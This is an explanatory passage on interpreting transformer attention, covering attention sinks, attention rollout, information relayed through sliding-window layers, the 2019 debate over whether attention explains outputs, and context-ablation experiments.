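A sink at the start of a text can account for most of a head's mean attention distance. Suppose that at position 1,001 a head puts 0.6 of its weight on the first token, 0.3 on the previous token and 0.1 on a token 50 back. Its mean distance is 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 605.3 tokens, and 600 of that comes from the sink. If we remove the first token and rescale the other weights to sum to 1, they become 0.75 and 0.25. The mean distance is then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 50 = 13.25 tokens, and the head seems to attend mostly to nearby text.

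Rescaling can introduce its own error when little weight is left. If a row puts 0.99 on the first token and 0.01 on a token 500 back, its corrected distance is 500, although the head was nearly inactive. Vig and Belinkov's distance formula limits this problem by pooling all rows before dividing, so a row with 0.01 left adds only 0.01 to the total weight. They rescaled each row to compute entropy, but skipped tokens that gave more than 90 percent of their attention to the first token. A corrected distance is easier to judge if the researcher also reports how much weight the correction removed.

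Removing only the first token may also not be enough. In the streaming experiment, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 3,360 with no initial tokens kept, 11.88 with one and 9.59 with four, so several tokens evidently acted as sinks. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to training texts that did not all begin with the same token. Gu and colleagues also cite earlier findings of sinks on periods and line breaks further into the text, which a correction for the first position would miss.

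Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a correction that does not require knowing where the sinks are. They rewrite a head's output as

$$y_i=\sum_{j}\alpha_{i,j}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at the position being read, and $f$ applies the head's value and output transformations, which turn $x_j$ into a vector that can be added to the residual stream. The size of a token's contribution is $\|\alpha_{i,j}f(x_j)\|$, so a token with a large attention weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ contributes little if $f(x_j)$ is short.

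In the example, if the first token's transformed value has a length of 0.05 and the other two each have a length of 1, the contributions are 0.03, 0.30 and 0.10. The last column shows these contributions rescaled to sum to 1.

| Token read | Attention weight | First token removed | Weighted by value length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token, 1,000 back | 0.60 | – | 0.07 |
| Token 50 back | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
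| Previous token | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Mean distance | 605.3 | 13.25 | 82.1 |

The sink's share falls from 60 to 7 percent, but the mean distance is still six times what it is when the first token is excluded, because even a small share at a distance of 1,000 raises the mean a lot. The shares therefore describe this head better than the mean.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested the method on BERT, an older model that has no causal mask and fills in masked words. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT attends heavily to the separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage, and that changing this attention hardly affected its predictions. On 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, the rank correlation between weight and value length was −0.69 for the separator and only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The separator's vectors tended to be short when its weights were large, so it contributed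 little. For ordinary tokens, value lengths in a typical head varied by about 22 percent around their average. The weights alone are therefore a reasonable guide to what BERT's heads take from most words, but are badly misleading for the special tokens.

A vector's length still doesn't measure how much information it carries. A head could add a long vector that is identical in every text and so carries no information about the current text. A short vector can matter if later layers respond strongly to its direction.

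For the story of the hidden key, these checks favor the first premise. The word "pot" appears in the opening scene but is not the first token, and the head attends to it at "blue", where it is relevant. The pattern would look more like a sink if the head also gave "pot" most of its weight at unrelated words, or if the value at "pot" were close to zero.

### Whether sinks carry information after all

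*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studies models that take in video and sound as well as text, disputes that sinks are merely a place to discard weight. Because most tokens attend strongly to the sink, its value vector is added to nearly all of their outputs, and the paper argues that this shared vector acts as a global signal that shapes what the model generates. Its method strengthened the signal, partly by letting sink tokens attend to later tokens, and improved results on seven sets of questions about videos.

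However, a vector can be "global" in the sense that it reaches every position without describing the whole text. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, point out that a start marker can read only itself under the causal mask, so it can't contain anything about the words that follow. They confirmed that its vector was nearly the same for every input in two Qwen models that process images and text. Such a vector can affect the computation, as a constant affects the result of a formula, but it carries no information from the beginning of the text.

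Zhu and colleagues then lifted the mask for the start marker in one layer while the model processed the prompt, so that the marker's vector could include information from the whole prompt. The new vector matched its own prompt better than 499 others in up to 68 percent of cases in one model and 97 percent in the other, against a chance level of 0.2 percent. Once the marker had specific content, the models attended to it less, by 2 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 52 in Qwen3-VL. On four sets of text questions, Llama's average score rose from 56.2 to 60.9 percent with the same style of prompt. The position can evidently carry useful information, but the mask ordinarily prevents it from doing so.

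Other sinks may carry some information. If a text has no start marker, the first token is a real word, and a head might sometimes attend to it for its meaning. Leaving out the first token discards those cases too. A period in the middle of a text can attend to everything before it, so a sink there could hold a summary of the preceding sentences.

### Models without sinks

Ran-Milo and colleagues cite *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) for a proof that certain computations require a sink. The proof applies to softmax, which forces the attention weights to sum to 1. Gu and colleagues trained several versions of a small model, with about 60 million parameters not counting those that represent the vocabulary, and found that sinks largely disappear without that constraint.

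| Attention design | Sink rate on first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Softmax with an extra learned key whose value is 0 | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Sigmoid, with no fixed sum | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, rescaled to sum to 1 | 30.24% | 3.74 |

The sigmoid function turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others, so all the weights in a row can be small at once. Sinks nearly vanished with this design and returned when the experimenters rescaled the weights to sum to 1. In a model with a billion parameters, switching from softmax to sigmoid cut the sink rate from 45 to 2.5 percent and raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

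The version with an extra key is the most direct evidence against the first premise. The extra key's value is fixed at zero, so weight placed on it adds nothing to the head's output. Yet 73 percent of the heads formed a sink on it, and the model predicted text as well as before.

Xiao and colleagues tried a smaller change, adding 1 to the denominator of softmax so that the weights can sum to less than 1. This only partly worked, because a model of 160 million parameters still relied on several initial tokens. Its perplexity was 19.90 when the program kept one initial token and 18.01 when it kept four. Gated attention, which Ran-Milo and colleagues list among the designs reported to have little or no sink, multiplies a head's output by a learned factor between 0 and 1. This lets a head switch itself off without placing its weight on any particular token.

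These designs complicate comparisons between models. Suppose a gated head puts 0.75 of its weight on the previous token and 0.25 on a token 50 back, with a gate of 0.4. Its output is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 of the previous token's value and 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 of the farther token's value. The softmax head in the earlier example adds exactly the same to the stream if its sink has a value of zero. But the uncorrected mean distance is 13.25 for the gated head and 605.3 for the softmax head, so someone who compared the raw numbers would conclude that the softmax model looks much farther back. With the first token removed, both distances are 13.25.

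Comparisons within one model design also need the correction. Sinks are more common in the larger Llama 3.1 models, so the uncorrected average distance would tend to grow with model size even if the rest of the attention stayed the same. Comparisons between layers have the same problem. In Llama-2-7B, Xiao and colleagues found mostly local attention in the first two layers and heavy attention to the first token in all the layers above, so the uncorrected average would jump at the third layer.

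Sink rates are comparable only if they were measured with the same threshold, text length and use of a start marker. The rates of 99 percent for Llama 3 8B and 46 percent for Llama 3.1 8B come from closely related models of the same size, but one study used a threshold of 0.3 and the other used 0.8.

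## How distant information arrives through intermediate tokens

Premise 2, that a head's information originates at the position it attends to, is true in the first layer, where the residual stream at each position contains only that position's own token. But every layer adds what its heads have read from other positions, so from the second layer on, the stream at one position can hold information about many earlier ones. A head that attends to a nearby token may then pick up information that originated much farther back. In this kind of relay, information travels from a distant token to the current one through positions in between, over several layers.

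In the story of the hidden key, the late sentence begins "she knelt and lifted the blue". Suppose a head in layer 10 at "knelt" attends to the opening scene and adds information about the hiding place to the stream. In layer 20, a head at "blue" attends to "knelt", four tokens back, and copies that information. The second head's map shows a distance of 4, although the information comes from about 2,900 tokens back. The map can also mislead when a head at "blue" attends directly to the early "pot", because the stream there may already contain information from earlier words, such as "hides" and "key", and the map doesn't show which of it the head copies.

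Suppose a model has three layers, and each head can read only the current token and the 4 before it. Information from the token 12 back can move to the token 8 back in the first layer, to the token 4 back in the second, and to the current token in the third. The prediction can therefore depend on text 12 tokens back, although no attention distance exceeds 4. If the attention weight at each step is 0.1, the weight of the whole path is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

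### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, a method that adds up all such paths. It starts by averaging the attention maps of all heads in a layer, which gives one matrix $A^{(\ell)}$ per layer. It then mixes this matrix in equal parts with the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The identity matrix represents the residual stream, which keeps what was already at each position. Finally, it multiplies the matrices of all layers:

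$$\hat A^{(\ell)}=0.5\,A^{(\ell)}+0.5\,I,\qquad R=\hat A^{(L)}\hat A^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)}$$

Matrix multiplication combines the attention maps of different layers by multiplying the weights along each path and summing over the paths. For example, suppose a model has two layers, each with the invented map for "The dog chased its".

| Row for "its" | The | dog | chased | its |
|---|---|---|---|---|
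| Attention weights | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Mixed with the identity matrix | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.075 | 0.525 |
| Rollout over two layers | 0.136 | 0.504 | 0.084 | 0.276 |

Four paths lead from "The" to "its". The direct path, in which "its" attends to "The" in the second layer, has weight 0.05. The path through "dog", in which "dog" attends to "The" in the first layer and "its" attends to "dog" in the second, has weight 0.15 × 0.35 = 0.0525, slightly more than the direct path. The path through "chased" has weight 0.0075. In the fourth path, "its" attends to "The" in the first layer and keeps the result, which adds 0.026.

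Abnar and Zuidema tested the method on a six-layer model they had trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural (singular after "the key to the cabinets", for example). In each of 2,000 sentences, they replaced each input token in turn with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. Then they computed the rank correlation between these changes and the attention from the position that produces the answer.

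| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The weights identify the important tokens well in the first layer, where premise 2 holds, but poorly in later layers. Rollout improves with depth. But both did badly on a larger pretrained model that judges whether a film review is positive. Their correlation with another measure of importance, the sensitivity of the output to each input token, was 0.09 for the last layer's weights and 0.13 for rollout. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also objects that Abnar and Zuidema compared rollout only with raw attention, not with other methods of assigning relevance.

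Rollout uses only attention weights. It ignores the feed-forward networks, and it ignores the values, so an attention sink counts as a large contribution. It gives the residual stream half of the total in every layer, whatever the real proportion. All its quantities are positive, so two contributions that cancel each other in the model both count in full.

Abnar and Zuidema warn that a causal mask creates another problem, though their own models had none. Under a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. In the example, the share of "The" grows from 0.05 with one layer to 0.136 with two, and with enough layers it would approach the whole total. They recommend correcting for this before applying rollout to models with a causal mask.

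Their second method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each input token. A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, so the path in the three-layer model would carry 0.1 instead of 0.001. Even so, in the last layer of the verb model, the two methods matched the placeholder test about equally well (0.70 for flow and 0.71 for rollout). The ranking of tokens may therefore be informative even though the absolute numbers have no agreed meaning.

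### A bound on a token's influence

In their work on attention sinks, Barbero and colleagues used sums over paths to limit how sensitive one position can be to another. They considered a slight change in the starting vector $v_j^{(0)}$ of an early token and asked how much it could change the vector $v_i^{(L)}$ at a later position after all $L$ layers. Their bound is

$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_i^{(L)}}{\partial v_j^{(0)}}\right\|\le C^{L}\sum_{k_1,\dots,k_{L-1}}\bar\alpha^{(L)}_{i,k_{L-1}}\cdots\,\bar\alpha^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1}\,\bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,j}$$

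Each combination of intermediate positions $k_1,\dots,k_{L-1}$ is one path. The factor $\bar\alpha$ sums the attention weights of all heads between two positions, plus a term for the residual stream when the positions are the same. The constant $C$ is an upper bound on how much any single layer can amplify a change.

Unlike rollout, this formula accounts for the values and the feed-forward networks, but only through $C$. For the path with three weights of 0.1, the bound is 0.001 × C³, which is 0.008 if $C$ is 2 and 1 if $C$ is 10. Because later layers can amplify what they receive, the influence may be large even when the product of weights is small. It may also be small when the sum is large, since the formula gives only an upper limit.

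Barbero and colleagues also treat the attention weights as fixed by assuming that queries and keys do not depend on the vectors being varied, which keeps the formula readable. They leave out the normalization of vectors between layers as well. In a real model, a token can change where other tokens attend. In the story, the early "blue" may alter the key at "pot", right after it, and so cause the late "blue" to attend there. Neither the bound nor rollout measures this effect, which could be large even if the head copies nothing about the early "blue" itself.

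### Whether early layers read only nearby text

Attention maps from early layers would be easier to interpret if information from far back entered the residual stream only in later layers, because a nearby token would then hold information only about nearby text. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind tested whether this happens while studying how models recall facts. They suspected that roughly the first 10 to 20 percent of layers specialize in local processing, such as joining the fragments of a long word, and that information from more than 10 tokens back comes in later.

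For each token, they compared the residual stream from the full prompt with the residual stream from a prompt cut down to the last few tokens. The prompts came from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They subtracted the average vector over all tokens, then measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. If early layers process only local text, cutting the prompt should hardly change the stream in those layers.

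With 5 tokens left, the similarity was much higher in early layers than in later ones, falling gradually over the first 10 layers and then leveling off. But it was below 1 from the start, and even with 10 tokens left it usually stayed well below 1, so the team called the specialization "soft". They suggest squaring the similarity to interpret it, so 0.9 means the two streams share about 81 percent of their content.

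The similarity also depended on the kind of token. After the first layer, with only 10 tokens of the prompt left, it was extremely high for ordinary words and word fragments, lower for common words such as "the" and "of", and lowest for punctuation. One possible reason is that the model has to combine a fragment with its neighbors before it can do much with it, whereas at a comma it can immediately start collecting information from the whole clause. Another is that cutting the prompt can turn an ordinary period into an attention sink, in which case some of the difference is unrelated to the lost text.

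A commenter on the team's post interpreted the same curves differently. The curves for 5 and 10 remaining tokens fell together, mostly in the early layers. The commenter argued that if text more than 10 tokens back changes the stream mostly in the early layers, then the model also reads that text there, and layers don't specialize by distance. One of the experimenters replied that 5 and 10 tokens are both short distances, usually within one sentence, and that the team's claim was that early layers look 100 tokens back less often. The commenter then asked why the plot didn't include longer distances.

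The objection is good because an experiment that keeps at most 10 tokens cannot distinguish text 20 tokens back from text 500 back. Curves for 50 or 100 remaining tokens would help settle this. But both sides accept that some information from more than 10 tokens back reaches the stream within the first few layers. If so, premise 2 becomes unreliable early in the model.

### How far stacked windows reach in theory

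The clearest test of relays comes from models that cannot attend directly to distant tokens. Many recent models use local attention, or sliding-window attention. In *sliding window attention*, the machine-learning writer Raschka lists Gemma 3, OLMo 3, Xiaomi MiMo and Trinity Large as typical examples, and points out that two models with the same maximum context length can differ greatly in which tokens they read directly. Muse Glimmer, an open model that Meta released in August 2026, repeats a pattern of three layers with a 2,048-token window and one layer with full attention.

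DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, give the greatest distance from which information can arrive when all $L$ layers have a window of $W$ tokens, counting the current one:

$$R_L=L\,(W-1)$$

For the three-layer model, this gives 3 × (5 − 1) = 12 tokens. *LT2* (2026) proves the formula by induction. One layer reaches $W-1$ tokens back by definition. Each further layer adds another $W-1$, because it can read a position $W-1$ tokens back that has already gathered everything within the previous limit. With 32 layers, as in Llama 3.1 8B, and a window of 512, the limit is 16,352 tokens.

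Other sparse attention patterns carry information over long distances in fewer steps. *LT2* describes one in which each token can attend to its local window and to tokens 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on positions back. Information from 1,000 tokens back can then arrive in six steps, of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8 tokens. The distances in the attention maps of such a design reflect which jumps are permitted at least as much as where the information came from.

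Most of the actual influence comes from tokens well inside these limits. Suppose the heads in the three-layer model spread their attention evenly over the five tokens they can read, giving each a weight of 0.2. Rollout halves each weight to 0.1 and adds 0.5 for the current token. Only one path leads to the token 12 positions back, but many lead to closer tokens.

| Tokens back | Share of the rollout |
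|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.76 |
| 5–8 | 0.22 |
| 9–12 | 0.02 |

About a quarter of the total comes from farther back than any single head can read, but very little comes from near the limit.

For real models, MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* estimates an effective reach of about one window, regardless of depth. Ericsson (2025) explains the argument in *what i've been reading*. If attention is spread evenly across a window of size $W$ and there is no residual stream, information makes a random hop in each layer. Over $L$ layers, the spread of the total distance is about $0.29\,W\sqrt{L}$, so it grows more slowly than the number of layers. With a residual stream that keeps a share $\alpha$ of each vector, every hop multiplies the influence by $1-\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.95, the influence falls to 1 percent after about 1.5 windows.

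Depth does extend the reach even in this simplified model, contrary to the claim that it makes no difference. Information can move between tokens in any layer, so more layers allow more of these moves. The average distance is $L(1-\alpha)(W-1)/2$. With $\alpha=0.95$, that is about 0.8 windows for 32 layers and 1.6 for 64, both a small fraction of the theoretical limit. The assumption of even attention matters more. A head that puts 0.99 of its weight on one token passes on that token's contents almost undiluted, so a trained model could relay information much farther than the calculation suggests.

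### How far information travels in practice

DeLise and Cromelin measured relays in five open models by giving each a memory of 512 tokens. As each new token arrived, the program discarded the oldest token's keys and values and kept the rest as the model had computed them. In the control condition, the model received only the last 512 tokens as plain text and computed everything from scratch. Each prompt stated a secret code, continued with filler and then asked for the code. They took the most likely of four candidates as the answer, so guessing would score 25 percent.

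In one version, the phrase "The secret code is defined by the following identifier:" introduced the code. When the code was the oldest of the last 512 tokens, the models could no longer attend to this phrase. They still chose the right code in 95.8 percent of cases on average, against 40.2 percent in the control. The code was the same token in the same place in both conditions, but only the kept keys and values could reflect the phrase that had marked it as the secret. This directly contradicts premise 2, because attention to the code also delivered information about earlier words.

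The experimenters then moved the code itself out of reach, so that any information about it had to come from later tokens.

| Model | Code just out of reach | Code 8 tokens farther back |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 30% | near chance |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35% | near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98% | 96% |

A harder version put the code 32 to 256 tokens before the start of the final window. An instruction early in the prompt said that the code would follow a certain marker, and both appeared later. With less than a window of filler between the instruction and the marker, Muse Glimmer averaged 95.4 percent and Mistral 54.2 percent. With 512 tokens of filler or more, they averaged 62.9 and 39.9 percent, while the other models stayed close to chance.

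All these distances are far below the theoretical limit, so having a path does not guarantee that a model uses it. The published designs of Mistral and Muse Glimmer both include sliding windows, and training with these windows may have taught the models to relay information. DeLise and Cromelin caution that the models differ in many other ways. The memory limit also removed the first tokens, which serve as attention sinks, and this may have hurt the models with full attention for reasons unrelated to relays.

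The task may also make relaying look easier than it is. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) criticizes similar tests that hide an artificial sentence in a long text, because the sentence stands out and gives the model a strong signal to remember it. A birth year in an ordinary paragraph has no such signal. The same criticism applies to a secret code surrounded by filler about trees and weather.

Models that mix window layers with full-attention layers depend less on long relays. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) restricted how far back each kind of layer could read. Predictions that depend on distant text became much worse when the full-attention layers were restricted, but hardly changed when the other layers were. Tests of what each layer's vectors contained also showed that long-range information enters mainly at full-attention layers in the middle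 of the model. A window layer above can then read that information from a nearby token. In a model like Muse Glimmer, where three quarters of the layers cannot look more than 2,047 tokens back, the average attention distance over all layers can therefore be short even when distant text contributes to the prediction.

### What a missing path rules out

The absence of a path is stronger evidence than the presence of one. In the three-layer model, the mask blocks every path to the current position from the token 13 positions earlier, so that token cannot affect the current prediction.

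A path can have weight on it without influencing the answer, because the values along it may be close to zero, contributions may cancel, or later layers may not use what arrives. In one of Abnar and Zuidema's examples, "the article on NNP large systems", where "NNP" stands for a name, rollout gave high weight to both "article" and "systems". The verb should agree with "article", and the model got it right. The weight on "systems" shows that information about that word could reach the answer, but not that it helped produce it.

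In a model with full attention, the rule about missing paths excludes no earlier token, because softmax gives each one a weight above 0 and therefore a path, however weak. Some replacements for softmax give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly 0. If all of a token's paths contain such a zero, the token contributed nothing, although a different token in its place might have scored higher and received some weight.

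The rule also assumes that attention is the only connection between positions. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) finds that, in networks that label sequences, normalization that pools statistics over the whole sequence can carry context from outside the region a network nominally reads. Standard transformers normalize each position separately, so they don't have this channel. Some hybrid language models have a different one. They combine sliding-window attention with recurrent layers, which pass a compressed summary from token to token. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) explains that these models can reach text beyond the window only through that summary, which doesn't appear in attention maps.

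Training can shift a model's reliance from attention to recurrent memory. In *Short Window Attention Enables Long-Term Memorization*, larger attention windows did not help a hybrid model handle long texts. Training with short windows made the model rely less on attention and trained its recurrent memory better. Someone comparing two such models by their attention maps could easily misjudge which has the longer memory.

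Information can also travel through the text a model generates. Suppose a model with sliding windows writes a long story and mentions the blue pot again every few thousand words. Each mention can depend on the one before it, so the last may depend on the opening scene even if that scene lies far beyond the limit set by the layers and windows. Because the information travels partly through the generated text, tracing paths only inside the model's layers would miss this dependence.

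## Testing whether distant text changes the prediction

Premise 3 is that the information attention brings from a distant token changes the prediction. An attention map can't confirm this, because it shows how a head divided its weight but not what the model would have predicted without the distant text. Researchers have tested the premise by changing the attention weights while keeping the text the same, and by changing the text and letting the model compute new weights. Experiments that changed the weights started a dispute in 2019 over whether attention explains a model's output.

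### The dispute over attention as explanation

Papers at the time often highlighted the words in a text that received the most attention and treated them as the reason for the model's answer. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on models that classify texts or answer questions about them. In most of these models, a recurrent network processed the text in both directions and produced one vector per word. A single attention layer gave each vector a weight, and a final layer turned the weighted sum into an answer, such as whether a film review was positive. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain the answer, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the answer.

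They compared the weights with two such measures. The gradient estimates how much the output would change if the input for a word changed slightly. The leave-one-out score is how much the output changes when the experimenter deletes the word. The table gives the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ), which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated.

| Task | Gradient, recurrent model | Leave-one-out, recurrent model | Gradient, model without recurrence |
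|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Posts about baseball | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| Hospital records with diabetes | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The last column comes from simpler models that process each word separately before the attention layer. Each vector in those models holds information about only one word, and the attention weights agree much better with the gradient. A recurrent network mixes each word with its neighbors before the attention layer, so the weight on one position partly reflects information from other words. Transformers also mix information between positions, which is why premise 2 fails for them.

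To test whether different attention weights lead to different answers, Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors fixed and shuffled the weights 100 times for each text. The output often hardly changed, even when one word had held most of the weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping a classifier's output within 0.01 of its original value. For one negative film review, the trained model attended strongly to "waste". The search moved that attention to "was", and the model's score stayed at 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). For records of patients with diabetes, however, changing the weights did change the answer, perhaps because a few words are strong signs of the disease.

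Jain and Wallace acknowledged that a trained attention layer might never produce the weights they had found. Wiegreffe and Pinter made this their main objection in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They accepted the weak correlations, but pointed out that the attention layer computes its weights from the text and that the rest of the model was trained together with it. Jain and Wallace had bypassed that layer and chosen new weights separately for each text. This gave them a lot of freedom, because the average film review in the collection has 179 tokens and the model combines all their vectors into a single score. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation for an answer doesn't make the first one false.

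They then ran their own tests on the same kind of recurrent classifier. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Single sentences from reviews | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent model, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
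| Word-by-word model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word model, weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word model, weights from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Forcing the recurrent model to weight all words equally lowered its scores only slightly on some tasks. On two others, sorting news articles and newsgroup posts by topic, the drop was less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded those two tasks because shuffling the weights reveals little about a model that doesn't depend on them.

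The word-by-word model processes each word without its neighbors. It did better with weights copied from the recurrent model than with equal weights, so the learned weights identify words that are useful on their own.

The adversary in the last row is a recurrent model that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to give the same outputs as the original while attending differently. Its training loss for each text was

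$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' output probabilities, and the KL divergence measures how far apart their attention weights are. A larger $\lambda$ rewards differences in attention more strongly. These attention weights came from one model that had to work for every text, whereas Jain and Wallace searched for weights separately for each text.

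Such models exist. On film reviews, the adversary scored 0.905, as high as the original model. But when the word-by-word model used the adversary's weights, it scored 0.700, lower than with equal weights. The adversary therefore attended to words of little use on their own and still classified the reviews well, presumably because the vectors at those words held information about the rest of the review.

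Both sides were partly right. Trained attention weights aren't arbitrary, and a reader may find the words they highlight a plausible reason for the answer. But Wiegreffe and Pinter warn against treating the weights as the one faithful account of how a model reached its output. Premise 3 requires a faithful account because it is about what caused the prediction.

### What carries over to transformers

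These results apply only in part to language models. The classifiers had a single attention layer between the word vectors and the answer, while a transformer has many heads whose outputs feed into later layers. If an experimenter changes the attention weights of one head in GPT-2 small, the other 143 may supply the same information, so an unchanged prediction would not show that the head's information was useless. The change may also alter the queries and keys of later heads and so redirect their attention.

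A language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which also leaves less room for different attention weights to produce the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that shuffling the attention weights was least likely to leave the output unchanged on the task with the most open-ended answers, questions about news articles. But the mixing of information between positions that probably caused the weak correlations also happens in transformers.

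*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies small transformers on a task with a known solution. "Myopic" in the title refers to research methods that inspect one part of a network at a time, such as a single attention map, not to models that don't look ahead.

The task uses bounded Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types, with a limit on nesting depth. For example, "[()]" is correct and "([)]" is not. To predict a closing bracket, a model must identify the last unmatched open bracket, which may be far back. One would therefore expect an attention head to put its weight on that bracket. Some earlier studies had found this pattern, called stack-like because a programmer would use a stack for the task.

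Wen and colleagues prove that other patterns work equally well. They consider a two-layer transformer whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Adding a complete pair such as "()" earlier in the text should not change which bracket must close next. If the pair's two contributions to the second layer didn't cancel, enough added pairs would drown out the information about the open bracket. Under mild conditions, perfect prediction at every length therefore requires

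$$e^{s_o}v_o+e^{s_c}v_c=0$$

Here $s_o$ and $s_c$ are the attention scores of the opening and closing brackets, and $v_o$ and $v_c$ are their value vectors, each with its mean subtracted. The condition limits how scores and values combine but does not require the head to attend to any particular bracket.

A prediction can depend on one particular token even when the attention map gives every token the same weight. Suppose a model has read a start marker followed by "( [ ]". Let an attention head's value vectors be (1, 0) for "(", (0, 1) for "[", (0, −1) for "]" and (0, 0) for the marker. With a weight of 0.25 on each token, the head's output is (0.25, 0). The square brackets cancel, and the positive first entry shows that a round bracket is still open, so the next closing bracket must be ")". With separate entries for each depth, a model can also determine which of several open brackets came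 last.

Wen and colleagues also trained two-layer models with one head per layer on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets. Every model predicted the last closing bracket with at least 97 percent accuracy. For each design, they trained 40 models from different random starting points and compared their attention maps on the same 16 brackets by summing the squared differences between attention weights. The average difference was 2.20 for models with position encodings and 2.27 for models without them, not far below the 2.85 for randomly generated maps. When they fixed the first layer to pass on only type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24, so constraining the design can make the learned patterns much more alike.

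However, the models matched each other only on short sequences. On sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, models with a fixed first layer did worse the further they departed from the cancellation condition. Still, the result means that we cannot tell from the attention weights alone which tokens the prediction depends on. Changing the attention weights in a particular trained model could nevertheless ruin its prediction.

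### Changing the text instead of the weights

In context ablation, researchers remove, mask or scramble part of the earlier text and see whether the prediction changes, so they don't have to interpret attention weights. In the story of the hidden key, suppose the model gives "pot" a probability of 0.80 with the opening scene and 0.05 without it. Removing the scene raises the loss from 0.22 to 3.00, so this prediction depends heavily on the scene. The test covers every route by which the scene could affect the prediction, including relays through intermediate tokens.

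The simplest method is truncation, which gives the model only the last part of the text. Truncation also changes the positions of the remaining tokens and makes a different token the first one, which can shift the attention sink. Masking keeps the full text in place but blocks attention to the distant part, so the remaining tokens keep their positions. The mask has to apply at every position after the hidden text. If it applied only at the last position, information about the hidden text could still reach that position through the tokens in between.

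Shuffling the distant words keeps the vocabulary but destroys the order. If the prediction stays the same, the model may be using the topic or the presence of certain words, but not the structure of the distant sentences. Replacing the distant text with part of another document removes the topic as well.

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, used these methods on an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The model used about 200 tokens of context on average. It was highly sensitive to word order within the most recent sentence, but word order no longer mattered more than 50 tokens back. Khandelwal and colleagues concluded that the model represented distant text only as a rough topic.

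In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with transformers that accept about 8,000 tokens. Their main model, the Routing Transformer, has 490 million parameters and 22 layers. Some heads in the top two layers can attend to similar content anywhere in the text, while all other heads attend only to nearby text. They measured the model's perplexity on 220,000 tokens from old books while varying how much earlier text it received. Perplexity stopped improving beyond about 2,000 tokens of earlier text, and shuffling or replacing up to 6,000 distant tokens made no notable difference to perplexity overall.

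A preliminary check had confirmed that some heads attended to text more than 5,000 tokens back, but on average this very distant text did not improve the model's predictions. This is the clearest evidence against premise 3 as a general rule.

However, distant text had large effects on some individual predictions. In one novel, the heading "Chapter IV" appeared 2,300 tokens before "Chapter V". When Sun and colleagues changed the earlier heading to "Chapter V", the loss on the later "V" rose by more than 10, so its probability fell by a factor of more than 20,000. About a tenth of the sampled tokens had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier, and for those, perplexity kept falling as the context grew to the limit of 8,000 tokens. Longer context also improved predictions of names and other rare words that the model reads in several pieces, mostly for the later pieces. It helped more with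 continuous works of fiction than with magazines or textbooks.

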